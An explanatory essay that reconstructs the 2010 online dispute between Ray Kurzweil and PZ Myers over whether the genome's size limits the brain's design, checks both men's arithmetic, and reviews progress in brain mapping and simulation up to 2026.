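# Ray Kurzweil and PZ Myers on the genome and the brain: the exchange of August 2010

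## What did Kurzweil say in August 2010, and was he misquoted?

In August 2010 two Americans, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the biologist PZ Myers, argued on their websites about how much of the human brain's design lies in the genes and how soon engineers could copy it. Kurzweil had become known for machines that read printed text aloud, and then for best-selling books. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he forecast that information technology would keep improving exponentially until machine intelligence surpassed human intelligence. Myers taught developmental biology, the study of how a fertilised egg becomes an organism, at the University of Minnesota Morris. He also wrote Pharyngula, a widely read blog on science and atheism, where he attacked creationists and anyone else he thought was promoting pseudoscience.

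Much of the dispute depends on what a few terms mean. An organism's genome is its complete DNA. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, the paired chemical units that make up the DNA sequence. Reverse-engineering the brain means working out how it operates well enough to build something that works on the same principles. A brain simulation is software that reproduces the activity of a brain, which is a more demanding goal. An engineer might learn how the visual system picks out edges and build a camera that does it the same way, without being able to reproduce what any actual brain is doing. Kurzweil, Myers and the press all switched between these two goals without making it clear, which caused some of the misunderstanding.

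### The exchange, 14 to 21 August

Kurzweil spoke by video link on 14 August to the Singularity Summit, an annual conference he had co-founded, which met that year in San Francisco. Wired reported on his forecast, and the technology site Gizmodo carried the same report. The science writer John Rennie quoted its opening in *How to Build a Brain Wrong*, where the reporter wrote that reverse-engineering the brain "so we can simulate it using computers may be just two decades away". The hardware described in the report was a computer capable of at least 36.8 petaflops (36.8 thousand trillion calculations a second) with 3.2 petabytes of memory. Terrence Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist who also spoke at the summit, agreed with Kurzweil that about a million lines of code might be enough to simulate a human brain. Kurzweil derived that figure from the size of the genome. The sentence that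 caused most of the trouble was the reporter's paraphrase of his starting point: "The design of the brain is in the genome."

On 17 August Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, attacked the claim that we will reverse-engineer the human brain within a decade, by which he took Kurzweil to mean software that simulates all of its functions. He called the sentence about the genome Kurzweil's fundamental premise and said it was utterly false. On his account, the genome holds a collection of molecular tools and some conditional rules for using them. The brain takes shape during development, through interactions among cells of which biologists understand only a fraction, so Kurzweil would have to simulate all of development to get his brain. Myers cited RHEB and FABP7, two proteins active in the brain, whose roles researchers found by experiment and could not have calculated from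 the sequences. He predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to feed an unknown protein sequence into a computer and get back a complete description of its functions. He also called Kurzweil a kook. Many people defended Kurzweil, and Myers answered them in an addendum, which appears below the post in the copy at Freethought Blogs, where he later moved his blog. He wrote there that the brain is "a computer of sorts" and that he saw no problem in principle with replicating it artificially. He objected to Kurzweil's grasp of biology, his underestimate of the difficulty, and his timeline.

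Kurzweil replied on 20 August, complaining that Myers had the date wrong by ten years and had mistaken an estimate for a method. He restated the estimate and supported it by observing that small circuits of neurons repeat an enormous number of times across the brain. A day later, in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers dismissed the complaint about the date as silly and maintained that the estimate was worthless whatever Kurzweil meant to do with it.

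Both of Kurzweil's complaints are justified, but more so against Myers than against Wired, because the errors appeared after the Wired report. The reporter's "two decades" was correct, and Kurzweil repeated the substance of the sentence about the genome in his own reply.

### One decade or two

In his statement before the talk, Kurzweil gave a timeline of two decades, and he had been naming much the same year for some time. In June 2010, he gave a talk called *The Power of Hierarchical Thinking* at another conference, the H+ Summit. According to a rough live transcript, he described a disagreement he had had on a panel a few months earlier with the head of the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate brain tissue on a supercomputer. The project's head expected a human-scale simulation of the cortex by 2018. Kurzweil told him that he might have a model with the right number of parts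 by then, but that getting it to function would take longer, "so I said 2029".

His critics date the forecast the same way. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* gives the year as 2029. The neurologist Steven Novella, who joined the argument on 23 August in The NESS's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), wrote that Kurzweil had previously predicted 2030. When Brian O'Keefe (2013) asked how long a functioning artificial brain would take, in the Fortune interview *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, Kurzweil answered that he had "consistently said 2029", which is a fair description at least for 2010.

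Myers probably got his single decade from a headline. Rennie quoted the report's "two decades" on the day Myers posted, but two versions of the year were in circulation. When Gizmodo reprinted Myers's post, its editors introduced it as an answer to the claim that we will reverse-engineer the brain by 2020, and linked to their own copy of the Wired report, which has "likely by 2020" in its address. By 18 August, the opening entry of *Kurzweil vs. Myers* (2010), a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, linked to the report with the words "Likely by 2030". The simplest explanation is that an early headline had the wrong year and an editor later corrected it. If so, a journalist made the mistake before Myers did, although the first sentence of the report, in the version Rennie had, would have given Myers the right figure.

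Aaron Saenz, a writer for the website Singularity Hub who attended the summit, said the shorter estimate came from Henry Markram, the director of Blue Brain. Saenz was sympathetic to Kurzweil, so his account calls for some caution, but it fits reports written before the dispute began. Markram had told the TED Global conference in July 2009 that a virtual model of the human brain was possible in ten years. Novella reported the prediction at the time on his blog at The NESS (2009), and so did New Atlas, under the headline *Scientist predicts functional artificial brain in 10 years*. If Kurzweil contrasted his own date with Markram's in August, as he had in June, a listener taking notes could easily have attributed Markram's date to him.

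Markram's forecast is awkward for Myers in another way. In the addendum at Freethought Blogs, Myers wrote that no one with any knowledge of the field was claiming that we would understand how the brain works within ten years. Markram, a neuroscientist in charge of a large simulation project, had promised a working model within that time. A team might simulate a brain without understanding it, but Myers had defined reverse-engineering in his attack as writing software that simulates the whole brain, so he could not easily insist on the difference.

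Myers never conceded the error about the date. In his rebuttal he wrote "I don't care," and added that he had not made an issue of the timescale and had said that it made no difference. Both claims are wrong. One of his charges in the addendum was that Kurzweil's timeline was absurd, and his reasoning, about what no competent person expects within ten years, depends on the figure of ten. He did not say in either the post or the addendum that the date doesn't matter. He did have an argument that works equally well against 2020 and 2030, which was that Kurzweil had no measure of how much neuroscientists know now or how much they still need to know. But he made it only on 21 August, after Kurzweil had corrected him.

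### An estimate or a method

Kurzweil's other complaint was more serious, because most of Myers's first post depends on the reading he objected to, that he was proposing to derive a brain from DNA. In his reply, which Myers quoted at length, Kurzweil wrote that the argument from the genome "is not a proposed strategy for accomplishing reverse-engineering". He explained that he had brought up the genome to answer people who think a system comparable to the brain would take trillions of lines of code. It was one of several arguments that the brain's design is less complex than they suppose.

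His talk in June is good evidence that he had not invented this explanation under pressure. There too he brought up the genome to answer a critic, the science writer John Horgan, who by Kurzweil's account had written that nobody would ever simulate a brain because it would take a trillion lines of code. Kurzweil asked where those lines were supposed to be. He said the genome compresses to the equivalent of perhaps half a million lines, and that the brain's trillions of connections come from repeating a modest design many times. His account of how researchers would reach a working model was separate and did not involve genes. It relied on brain scanning, whose resolution he said was doubling every year, and on the models that various groups had already made of some twenty brain regions, including the auditory cortex, the visual cortex and the cerebellum.

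The passage that Myers copied from the report contains a calculation that starts with the number of base pairs and ends with a number of lines of code, but it doesn't contain a procedure either. Myers misread his source on this point. The idea of "a simulation of the human brain derived from genomic data" is his own, as is the "clueless algorithm" whose first step would be to work out how each protein folds.

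Still, the misreading was an easy one to make. If a million lines of code are enough to simulate a brain, and the figure of a million comes from compressing DNA, a reader may well suppose that the lines come from the DNA. At least one person in Kurzweil's own audience heard something nearly as strong. According to notes on the June talk, on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he argued that the human genome encodes everything in the human brain. The exact wording is uncertain, because the same note-taker has Horgan demanding a quadrillion lines of code where the transcript has a trillion, and the transcript breaks off mid-sentence just where Kurzweil turns to the design of the brain. But the notes do suggest that he put the point loosely enough, in front of a friendly crowd, for people to take away more than he would later defend.

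"Everything in the brain" would include a person's memories and skills, which Kurzweil plainly did not think were in the genome. In a note added to his post the same day, Rennie quoted another remark by Kurzweil from the Wired report, that even a perfect simulation of the brain will do nothing "unless it is infused with knowledge and trained". Kurzweil wanted to measure the innate design, his term for what makes a brain able to learn, as opposed to what it has learned. That distinction was in the report from the beginning, though Myers left it out of his extract. Rennie, who thought Myers had refuted Kurzweil better than he could have himself, noticed the remark but gave Kurzweil no credit for it. He took it as an admission that we would have the hardware without the software, and said it might be the most infuriating part of the article.

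### What the complaints leave standing

In his reply, Kurzweil corrected the date and disowned the method, but he kept the claim that Myers had attacked hardest. He still called the genome the original source of the brain's design and used the genome's size to judge that design's complexity. Myers had objected that a brain's form comes from a long process of development, to which the genome is only one contributor. If that objection holds against the report in Wired, it also holds against Kurzweil's reply.

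Kurzweil also described a more modest goal in his reply than in the forecast he was defending. In his statement before the talk he had promised "fully modeling and simulating" the brain, but in the reply he says that he had spoken of reverse-engineering it "sufficiently to understand its basic principles of operation". That understanding could come many years before a full simulation. A neuroscientist might give a satisfactory account of what the cerebellum computes when someone catches a ball and still be nowhere near running a complete cerebellum on a computer. Kurzweil may well have used the milder wording at some point in the talk. But he attached the year 2029 to the stronger goal both before and after the reply. In June he gave it as his date for a functioning simulated cortex, and he gave it again in the interview with O'Keefe when asked about a functioning artificial brain. Myers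 therefore had good grounds for taking "reverse-engineer" to mean "simulate", and Kurzweil's correction of him was partly a retreat from his own earlier promise.

Myers did not comment on that retreat. In his rebuttal he did acknowledge the other clarification, granting that Kurzweil was "now at least clearly stating" that nobody could learn how to build a brain just by reading its DNA. The "now" is grudging, since Kurzweil had argued along the same lines two months earlier, but the concession ended the dispute over the supposed recipe for building a brain from DNA. Myers then challenged the estimate itself, denying that anyone can measure the information a process starts with and use it to set an upper limit on the complexity of the result.

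## Does the size of the genome limit how complex the brain's design can be?

The genome limits the complexity of the brain's innate design, but more loosely than Kurzweil thought. An engineer can learn very little from this limit about how hard the design would be to work out. Some of Kurzweil's arithmetic is wrong, though the errors weaken his argument less than one might expect.

### From base pairs to lines of code

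DNA has four chemical letters, so two bits can identify each base pair. Three billion base pairs therefore take six billion bits, or 750 million bytes. In the passage that Myers copied from Wired, Kurzweil rounds this up to 800 million. He then applies lossless compression, which rewrites data in fewer bytes from which a computer can recover the original exactly, and arrives at about 50 million bytes. He assigns half of that to the brain. At 25 bytes a line, those 25 million bytes equal a million lines of code.

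The starting figure is sound. In *whoops, ray manages to do it again…*, a critic at Weird Things first put the genome at 12 billion bytes by storing each letter as a two-byte character, but conceded in an addendum that two bits per letter are enough.

In an earlier talk, Kurzweil (2007) said that the genome, including the so-called junk DNA, would compress to between 50 and 100 million bytes because it is full of repeats, such as a sequence called Alu that he said occurs 300,000 times. Published results are far larger. Silva, Pratas and Pinho (2020), in *Efficient DNA sequence compression with neural networks*, compressed a whole human genome to about 561 million bytes. Szewczyk and Rahmann (2026), in *Hecate*, compared current tools on a complete human genome, and the best result works out at roughly 600 million. The repeats help less than Kurzweil expected because the copies have mutated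 since they arose, and a lossless compressor has to record every difference. Silva and colleagues mention human genomes stored in 4 million bytes, but those files contain only the differences from another human genome, which the recipient must already have.

Kurzweil's number is reachable if we leave out the DNA that appears to do nothing. Biologists can estimate how much of the genome matters by looking for stretches that natural selection has kept from changing. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) puts the share at 8.2%, or about 250 million bases. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease*, a later comparison of 240 mammal species, gives about 13% under some constraint and 3.5% under the strongest. The table converts these shares into amounts of data, at two bits a base without further compression,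 and then into lines of code at Kurzweil's rate.

| What is counted | Millions of bytes | Millions of lines |
|---|---|---|
| Whole genome, uncompressed | 750 | 30 |
| Whole genome, best lossless result above | 561 | 22 |
| 13% under some constraint | 93 | 3.7 |
| 8.2% under constraint | 62 | 2.5 |
| Kurzweil's compressed genome | 50 | 2 |
| 3.5% most strongly constrained | 25 | 1 |

So 50 million bytes is a fair guess at the size of the functional part of the genome, but Kurzweil was wrong to describe it as the result of lossless compression of the whole genome.

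How much this matters depends on how Kurzweil used the number. He was arguing against trillions of lines of code, and a single trillion, at 25 bytes a line, would fill more than 30,000 uncompressed genomes. The share of the genome he gave to the brain is a guess, since many genes serve both the brain and other organs, but counting the whole genome would only double the total. The conversion into lines is also loose, since in June he had said half a million. Errors of this size don't undermine an argument against trillions of lines, but they are much more serious for a claim that a million lines would be enough.

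### Myers's proteins and his processor

Myers's main objection does not depend on whether the numbers are right. He wrote that the genome is the data, not the program. The program is the development of the organism, in which the regulatory parts of the genome interact with the environment and use the data to build a body. He used proteins as examples of how much the data leaves out. RHEB has only 184 amino acids, but to understand it a biologist has to know that it activates one complex of proteins and inhibits another, and how both fit into the regulation of cell growth. FABP7 has 132, and what it does in the developing brain depends on signals that pass between neighbouring cells. Myers accused Kurzweil of pretending that 12 bytes were enough for RHEB and 8 for FABP7.

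Kurzweil had not given these figures, and they are miscalculated. Three base pairs, at two bits each, code for each amino acid, so the coding sequence of RHEB takes 184 × 3 × 2 = 1,104 bits, or 138 bytes. FABP7 takes 99 bytes. Myers seems to have allowed one byte per amino acid and divided by 16, the ratio of 800 million to 50 million. But that ratio is an average over the whole genome, and there is no reason to apply it to one gene. "Protein is incompressible", a 1999 paper that Szewczyk and Rahmann cite, found that looking further back along a protein soon stops helping to predict the next amino acid. Most amino acids can be spelled several ways in DNA, so a compressor that ignored the choice might shrink RHEB to about 100 bytes, but not to 12.

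A hundred bytes is still much less than biologists have written about RHEB, but a cell inherits the gene's sequence, not a description of what the protein does. The protein's effects follow from its chemistry and from the other molecules it meets, and the cell makes most of those from other genes already counted in Kurzweil's total. Myers showed that people can't easily work out a protein's function from its sequence. That is a good reason to expect slow progress, but it doesn't show that the brain's design must contain more information than the genome.

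In his rebuttal, Myers argued that the starting amount of information does not limit the brain's complexity, because later interactions keep adding more. He compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel processor and announces how little information it takes to create operating systems, computer games and Microsoft Word. He added that a perfect emulator of the chip would not come with the game Halo: Reach.

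The analogy confuses hardware with software. Programmers write the game separately and load it onto the machine, much as experience gives a person memories and skills, which Kurzweil had left out of his estimate. The proper parallel is that the size of a chip's design files limits how complicated its circuits can be, which is true.

### What development can add

Whether interactions can add information depends on how we measure it. The measure that suits Kurzweil's argument is description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the size of the shortest program that produces a given thing. *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025) uses this definition to test language models, which must write short programs that output a given sequence of audio, text or human DNA.

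By this measure, something can look very complicated and still be simple. Kurzweil used the example of the Mandelbrot set. To draw it, a computer takes each point *c* in the plane, starts from zero, and repeatedly squares the current value and adds *c*. If the values never grow without limit, the computer colours the point black. The picture has fresh detail at every magnification and could fill billions of bytes, yet Kurzweil said its design was "six letters long". That figure is slightly too low, since the formula leaves out the loop, the test for unlimited growth and the computer itself, but the whole program still takes only a few lines. However long it runs, the picture's description length stays at those few lines plus the chosen size and magnification. It would still be hard to work out the formula from the picture alone, and impossible to tell from the formula what lies at a given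 spot without running it.

The same reasoning gives a limit for the brain:

brain's innate design ≤ genome + cellular machinery and physics + input from surroundings + cost of translation into computer code

The interactions among genes, proteins and cells are not counted separately, because they follow from things already counted. Myers was wrong about this. Only chance and outside input can add anything, and *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) lists both among the sources of variation that no one could predict from the genome. Chance lengthens the exact description of any particular brain, but an engineer who wants a working brain rather than a copy of a particular one can use random numbers instead.

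Kurzweil counted the genome and treated the other three terms as small enough to ignore. Myers thought that the cell and its surroundings contribute a great deal. He also said that Kurzweil would have to simulate all of development, which amounts to saying that translation takes a lot of computation.

The cellular machinery is a fairly weak objection to Kurzweil's argument. A fertilised egg starts out with proteins and chemical packaging around its DNA, and the DNA could do nothing without them. But Mitchell and Cheney (2024) point out in *The Genomic Code* that the previous generation's genome directed their production, so most of this information is already in the count. They also observe that evolution never had to encode the physics of protein folding or membranes. An engineer would have to include that physics in a simulation, but its basic laws can be written down briefly.

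Description length doesn't account for running time. A program that simulated an embryo atom by atom might be fairly short, but no computer could finish running it. To write a usable program, programmers would have to replace the chemistry with shortcuts, and each shortcut needs its own code. A standard theorem holds that moving from one programming language to another changes description lengths by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator. The theorem doesn't specify that amount, and nobody knows how long a practical translator from cell chemistry to software would be. Software might even express some of the brain's functions more briefly than DNA does, since computers do arithmetic far more easily than neurons. Kurzweil assumed that the translation would add little code. Without that assumption, a million lines is not an upper limit on the length of a usable program.

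A short program may also be hard to find. Kurzweil told his audience in 2007 that the compressed genome was smaller than Microsoft Word and so had a level of complexity that we can manage. But people wrote Word in parts that other people could read and correct, a constraint that evolution did not have. Mitchell and Cheney describe a genome in which most traits depend on a great many genetic variants and most variants affect several traits. Twenty-five million bytes organized that way could take far longer to understand than a much larger program written by engineers.

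### The brain and its surroundings

In his reply, Kurzweil tried to set the environment aside by claiming only that the genome constrains the information in the brain "prior to the brain's interaction with its environment". Novella answered at The NESS that no brain exists prior to that interaction. He said the visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, binocular vision needs the use of both eyes, the motor system needs movement against gravity, and the language areas need to hear language. Weird Things raised much the same objection, asking what information a brain could contain before it had begun to form.

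This criticism is correct about Kurzweil's wording, and some biologists would go further. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* treats the idea that the genome "encodes" an organism as a metaphor, because even producing a protein depends on normal conditions outside the genome, and outside factors can redirect development without changing the DNA.

But a cause can be necessary and still carry very little information. In many species of turtle, the temperature of the egg determines whether the hatchling is male or female, which is one bit of information. Children in Lagos and Oslo both develop a working visual cortex though they look at different things, so the design can't depend much on the details of what they see. They all need light, objects, gravity and people who talk to them. An engineer would also have to provide these, but not invent them. Kurzweil could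 have answered the objection by claiming that the genome limits the design of a brain that will develop in any ordinary human surroundings.

Some animals also need less from their surroundings than Novella's list suggests. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) notes that in at least some species, circuits assembled from genetic instructions provide abilities before any learning. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, give the examples of spiders, which can build webs soon after birth, and rats, which have an innate fear of the smell of foxes. Young rats form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, although they have to learn what goes on it. Human babies can do much less, so they depend more on experience. A simulated newborn might therefore need a body, or a good substitute,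 and years of upbringing before anyone could tell whether it worked, and Kurzweil's byte count leaves this out.

### Repeated modules

Kurzweil's second reason for thinking the design is simple was that it is repetitive. In his reply, as Myers quoted it, he said that the cerebellum contains a module, a small circuit with four types of neurons, that recurs about ten billion times. He said the cortex has a considerably more complex pattern-recognition module that recurs about a billion times. He granted that the connections between modules also contain information, but said that they too are highly repetitive.

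The number of copies of a module adds very little to the length of a description. Ten billion can be written in 34 bits, and if Kurzweil's number was wrong by a factor of a thousand, correcting it would change the total by only about ten bits. The length depends mainly on the size of the module and of the rules for connecting and varying it. In 2007, Kurzweil estimated the whole design of the cerebellum at a few tens of thousands of bytes, but he didn't show how he had arrived at the figure. He described the design as an instruction to build the module, repeat it, and add random variation within certain limits each time.

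Myers agreed that the cortex consists of similar elements repeated in broad arrays. He objected that each pyramidal neuron, the most common type of cell there, is also "as unique as a snowflake", that the differences matter, and that the genome doesn't specify them. He wrote that a brain of identical neurons wouldn't work and certainly wouldn't reproduce Ray Kurzweil. All of that may be true, but Kurzweil had not proposed identical neurons, and the snowflake comparison weakens Myers's argument. Snowflakes differ because physical laws that can be stated briefly act on slightly different conditions, so making snow doesn't require a plan of each flake. If the differences between neurons are not in the genome, they must come from chance, which is easy to imitate, or from the surroundings. Reproducing a particular person is a different project, and Kurzweil himself estimated that describing the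 state of a mature brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes.

Novella raised a better objection at The NESS. He wrote that describing one module and then saying "repeat 1 billion times" isn't enough, because each copy has its own meaningful pattern of connections to other brain regions and to the body. The primary visual cortex is laid out as a grid that matches the visual field, which makes it one of the easiest regions to reverse-engineer and a poor guide to the regions that handle abstract thought. The neuroscientist Christof Koch made a related complaint in a 2013 review of Kurzweil's book *How to Create a Mind*, excerpted in Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year*. He wrote that brains are built from hundreds of distinct types of nerve cell, not "billions of identical LEGO blocks", and that we barely understand their elaborate wiring rules.

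Both men make it hard to believe that the cortex is one circuit copied a billion times, but they don't show that its design is too big for the genome. Suppose there are 500 types of cell, and that one byte gives the chance that a cell of one type connects to a nearby cell of another. A table of all the pairs would take 250,000 bytes, or 1% of what Kurzweil allowed for the brain. Real wiring rules must also deal with distance, timing and long-range targets, so the true figure is surely larger, but his allowance leaves a lot of room. The genome has to account somehow for any pattern of connections that is both meaningful and innate, so Kurzweil's total already includes it. The limit can be established without the modules, though they help to explain how a small genome can produce a large brain.

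### How much wiring can a genome specify?

Several groups have studied this question with artificial neural networks. Shuvaev and colleagues, who include Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, share Kurzweil's premise that the size of the genome sets an approximate upper limit on the information one generation passes to the next. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of every possible connection between them takes about 90,000 bits, which its genome could easily hold. The human cortex has around ten billion neurons, and a list of its connections would take at least 10^15 bits, five or six orders of magnitude more than the genome contains. Shuvaev and colleagues call this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the gap at six orders of magnitude or more. The human genome therefore can't list the cortex's connections and must contain rules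 for making them.

Rules of that kind are easy to write. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" will wire a grid of any size. But Shuvaev and colleagues point out that simple rules and stereotyped modules don't normally produce anything as specific as web-building or a fear of foxes. So they tested whether a small set of rules could produce a network with a specific skill. They gave every artificial neuron a binary label to represent the molecules on a cell's surface. A small "genomic" network used the labels of any two neurons to calculate the strength of their connection, and so generated all the connections of a much larger network. The researchers then trained the large network on its task for a while, retrained the small one to reproduce the improved connections, and repeated the cycle hundreds of times.

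In the test on handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 parameters and the genomic networks had 1,973, a compression of 322 times. The large network generated from them recognised 94% of the digits with no further training, against 98% for one trained in the ordinary way. When the compression was raised to 1,038 times, the score fell to 79%. On a harder set of colour photographs, a network compressed 92 times scored 76%, against 89% after full training. A network for playing a video game kept nearly all its skill when compressed about 3,500 times. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extended the method to networks made of modules, and again found that heavily compressed versions performed as well as those trained directly. In one of its two tasks, the modules settled into much the same simple structure, while the other task needed richer patterns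 of routing, which is a small point in Novella's favour.

These results support Kurzweil in principle, because they show that a short description can specify a large network that works from the start. The compression is far short of the hundred thousand times or more that the cortex would need. But Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that the smallest possible genomic network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger networks should allow much greater compression. They also say that their procedure is not a realistic model of how brains develop. It requires training the large network first and then compressing what it has learned, and someone trying to write Kurzweil's million lines would have no working brain in software to compress.

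## Does exponential growth support a date around 2030?

Kurzweil's date doesn't depend on his estimate of the brain's complexity, since even a simple design could take a century to work out if researchers learned slowly. In his reply he defended the date separately, arguing that knowledge of the brain is growing exponentially and that people who extrapolate in a straight line expect too little. His example was the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the whole human DNA sequence. Halfway through its 15 years, he wrote, the project had finished only 1% of the genome. But the amount was doubling every year, and seven doublings multiply 1% by 128, so the project was seven years from completion.

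### What happened in the genome project

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Passes Midpoint* (1998) puts the halfway point in 1998. In October of that year, *New Goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (Collins, Patrinos, Jordan and colleagues, 1998) reported that about 6% of the sequence was complete, six times Kurzweil's figure of 1%. The project's leaders declared it finished in April 2003, with about 92% of the genome done. The finished amount therefore doubled about every 14 months on average, close to the yearly doubling Kurzweil described. If only 1% had been complete at the halfway point, yearly doubling would have finished the project in 2005, its original deadline and two years later than it actually finished.

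The project sped up suddenly, which the average doesn't show. According to *The Human Genome Sequence Expedition*, it took 15 months to go from 10% to 90% of the genome, counting rough drafts, which is a doubling about every five months. In *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing*, Russo reported that Bob Waterston, who ran one of the main sequencing centres, attributed the acceleration to better machines and to an announcement by a private company, Celera, that it would sequence the genome too. New funding also helped. *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project*, a press release from NHGRI, the American institute that funded much of the work, lists $81.6 million in new grants, and about $77 million from the Wellcome Trust for the following 12 months. Kurzweil was right that a project can look hopeless halfway through its schedule and still finish early. But this one did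 so partly because a rival appeared and funders responded, which nobody could have predicted from a growth curve in 1995.

Unlike brain researchers, genome researchers could also work out how much was left to do, because they knew the genome had about three billion bases and could count the finished ones.

### Myers and the penny

In his rebuttal, Myers's main objection to the date was that Kurzweil had given no baseline for his exponential growth, and no way to measure how much we know about the brain, how much we need to know, or how quickly we are learning it. He asked why Kurzweil didn't say 5 years, or 50. He suspected Kurzweil of choosing a date too distant for anyone to foresee the technology, or to remember the forecast when it failed. He added that "exponential" is not a magic word, since if he put a penny in the bank today, he would not have a million dollars in 20 years.

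A million dollars is 100 million pennies, so a penny would have to double about 27 times to become a million dollars, or once every nine months for 20 years. At 5% interest, it would grow to less than three cents in that time. If it doubled every year, as Kurzweil said the genome project had, it would grow to about $10,500. All three are exponential growth, so calling growth exponential isn't enough to support a date.

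The example also shows that the doubling time is the most important of the missing numbers. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand, so if knowledge of the brain doubled every year, Kurzweil could have overestimated the starting point a thousandfold and been only ten years late. A mistake about the doubling time would matter much more, because it would lengthen every step. He did have a rate for brain scanning, and had said in June that its resolution was doubling every year. But a sharper image of the brain does not explain it, and he offered no reason to think that understanding would keep pace.

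Myers overstated his remaining charge, that Kurzweil had not explained how anyone would reverse-engineer the brain. In his reply, Kurzweil listed several kinds of research, including studies of single neurons, scans of the connections between them, and models of clusters of neurons. Myers recommended physiology, molecular biology, genetics and development, and saw "a long hard slog ahead" in all of them, but neither man's list included a timetable.

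### Problems that get harder

Novella accepted that some technologies improve exponentially and that people underestimate them. He objected at The NESS that the genome was the perfect example for Kurzweil because its last 10% was as easy to decode as its first, whereas other problems get harder as researchers advance. He thought the brain was one of these harder problems, since each discovery about it had revealed further complexity. His other example was speech recognition, Kurzweil's speciality, where each additional 1% of accuracy might be ten times as hard to gain as the one before.

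Novella meant these figures only as an illustration. If tools double in power every year, they become ten times as powerful about every three years and four months. Accuracy would then rise by 1% in each such period, so exponential progress in the tools would produce slow, steady progress on the problem.

Speech recognition turned out to be a poor example, because neural networks greatly improved it within a few years. The genome would have supported Novella's argument better than he realised. The 8% that the Human Genome Project left out in 2003 consisted mostly of highly repetitive DNA that the machines of the time could not piece together. Researchers did not publish a complete sequence until 2022, so the last 8% took longer than all the rest.

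### Maps and simulations of the brain in 2026

Kurzweil's stronger goal was a full simulation of the human brain by 2029. Researchers in this field now often speak of brain emulation, a simulation that behaves like the brain because it has the same internal causes. Emulation requires a map of the brain's wiring, recordings of its activity, and software that combines them.

Brain maps have advanced the most. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of a female fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* presents the first finished map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord (illustrated in Januszewski and Jain, 2026). A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 600,000 times as many as a fly's.

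No one has yet mapped a whole mouse brain, but the expected cost has fallen sharply, which is the kind of late acceleration Kurzweil was counting on. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that the job could take 17 years, and that paying people to correct the computer's tracing of neurons would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), thinks that five years and a few hundred million dollars at most could be enough. One reason is a program from Google that cuts the human checking by a factor of about 80.

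Recording has improved more slowly. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that the data rate of neural recordings, which is the number of neurons multiplied by how often each is sampled, has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. That is one doubling every two and a half years. Yearly doubling would have multiplied the rate by about 130,000. The best optical methods can record a million neurons in a mouse about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Schons estimates that recording every neuron in a human brain would take 17.2 trillion measurements a second, 860,000 times as many. Reaching that would take about 20 more doublings, or 20 years at Kurzweil's rate and 50 at the rate since 2008. Scientists might not need complete recordings if they could work out what neurons do from their wiring and chemistry, but the report describes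 this as an unsolved problem.

The largest simulation so far matches the human brain in its number of neurons but not in its speed or connections. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. According to Schons, the program ran at 1/120 of natural speed, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. The team had no wiring map, so they guessed the connections from an MRI scan of one author's brain, though the scan was far too coarse to show individual cells. They gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth as many connections as a real one has. Kurzweil had told Markram to expect much the same.

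His estimate of the hardware has also held up fairly well. Schons estimates that a simple human-scale model needs one to three petabytes of memory and about 10,000 petaflops, so the figures in the Wired report were about right for memory and too low for speed by a factor of about 270. Computers of that size exist, but researchers lack the data to specify how the simulated neurons should behave.

Smaller models work better, within narrow limits. A group at Berkeley used the fly map to build a model that responds to simulated sugar with activity much like that of a feeding fly. The group had to silence most of the model's neurons to get this result, and the model can't learn or fly. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) mentions a model of 230,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex, about 0.3% of the mouse's brain. Even the worm *C. elegans* is still hard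 to record because it wriggles. The best recordings capture only about half of its neurons, and only when researchers hold it still.

Kurzweil will almost certainly miss his date for a full simulation. The Allen Institute expects it to take a few decades to emulate the human brain, and three to eight years to emulate the brain of a fly or a young zebrafish. Schons gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for a human brain and says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. He expects AI to speed up some of the work a great deal, but doubts that the whole process will speed up as much, because much of it is handling tissue, which can go only as fast as the chemistry allows. In 2023 he found the whole idea absurd, but he now thinks his readers may live to see it.

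The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people. Collecting the scans will take five years, so it will finish after 2029, and scanners of this kind can't pick out single neurons. The model may predict a person's brain activity without reproducing the circuits that cause it.

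Kurzweil's milder goal, understanding the brain's "basic principles of operation", is much harder to judge. Novella complained at The NESS that the phrase was vague enough for Kurzweil to claim success at any point, and that one could argue we already understood the basics in 2010. That is still true. A more useful test is whether researchers know enough to build something that works on the same principles as a whole brain, and they are not close to that. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a central unresolved question is which biological details a faithful model needs. It might have to include hormones, the glial cells that surround neurons, or particular proteins. In *The brain, solved*, a September 2026 introduction to a special issue on the brain, Gawrylewski expects the mind to occupy scientists for generations.

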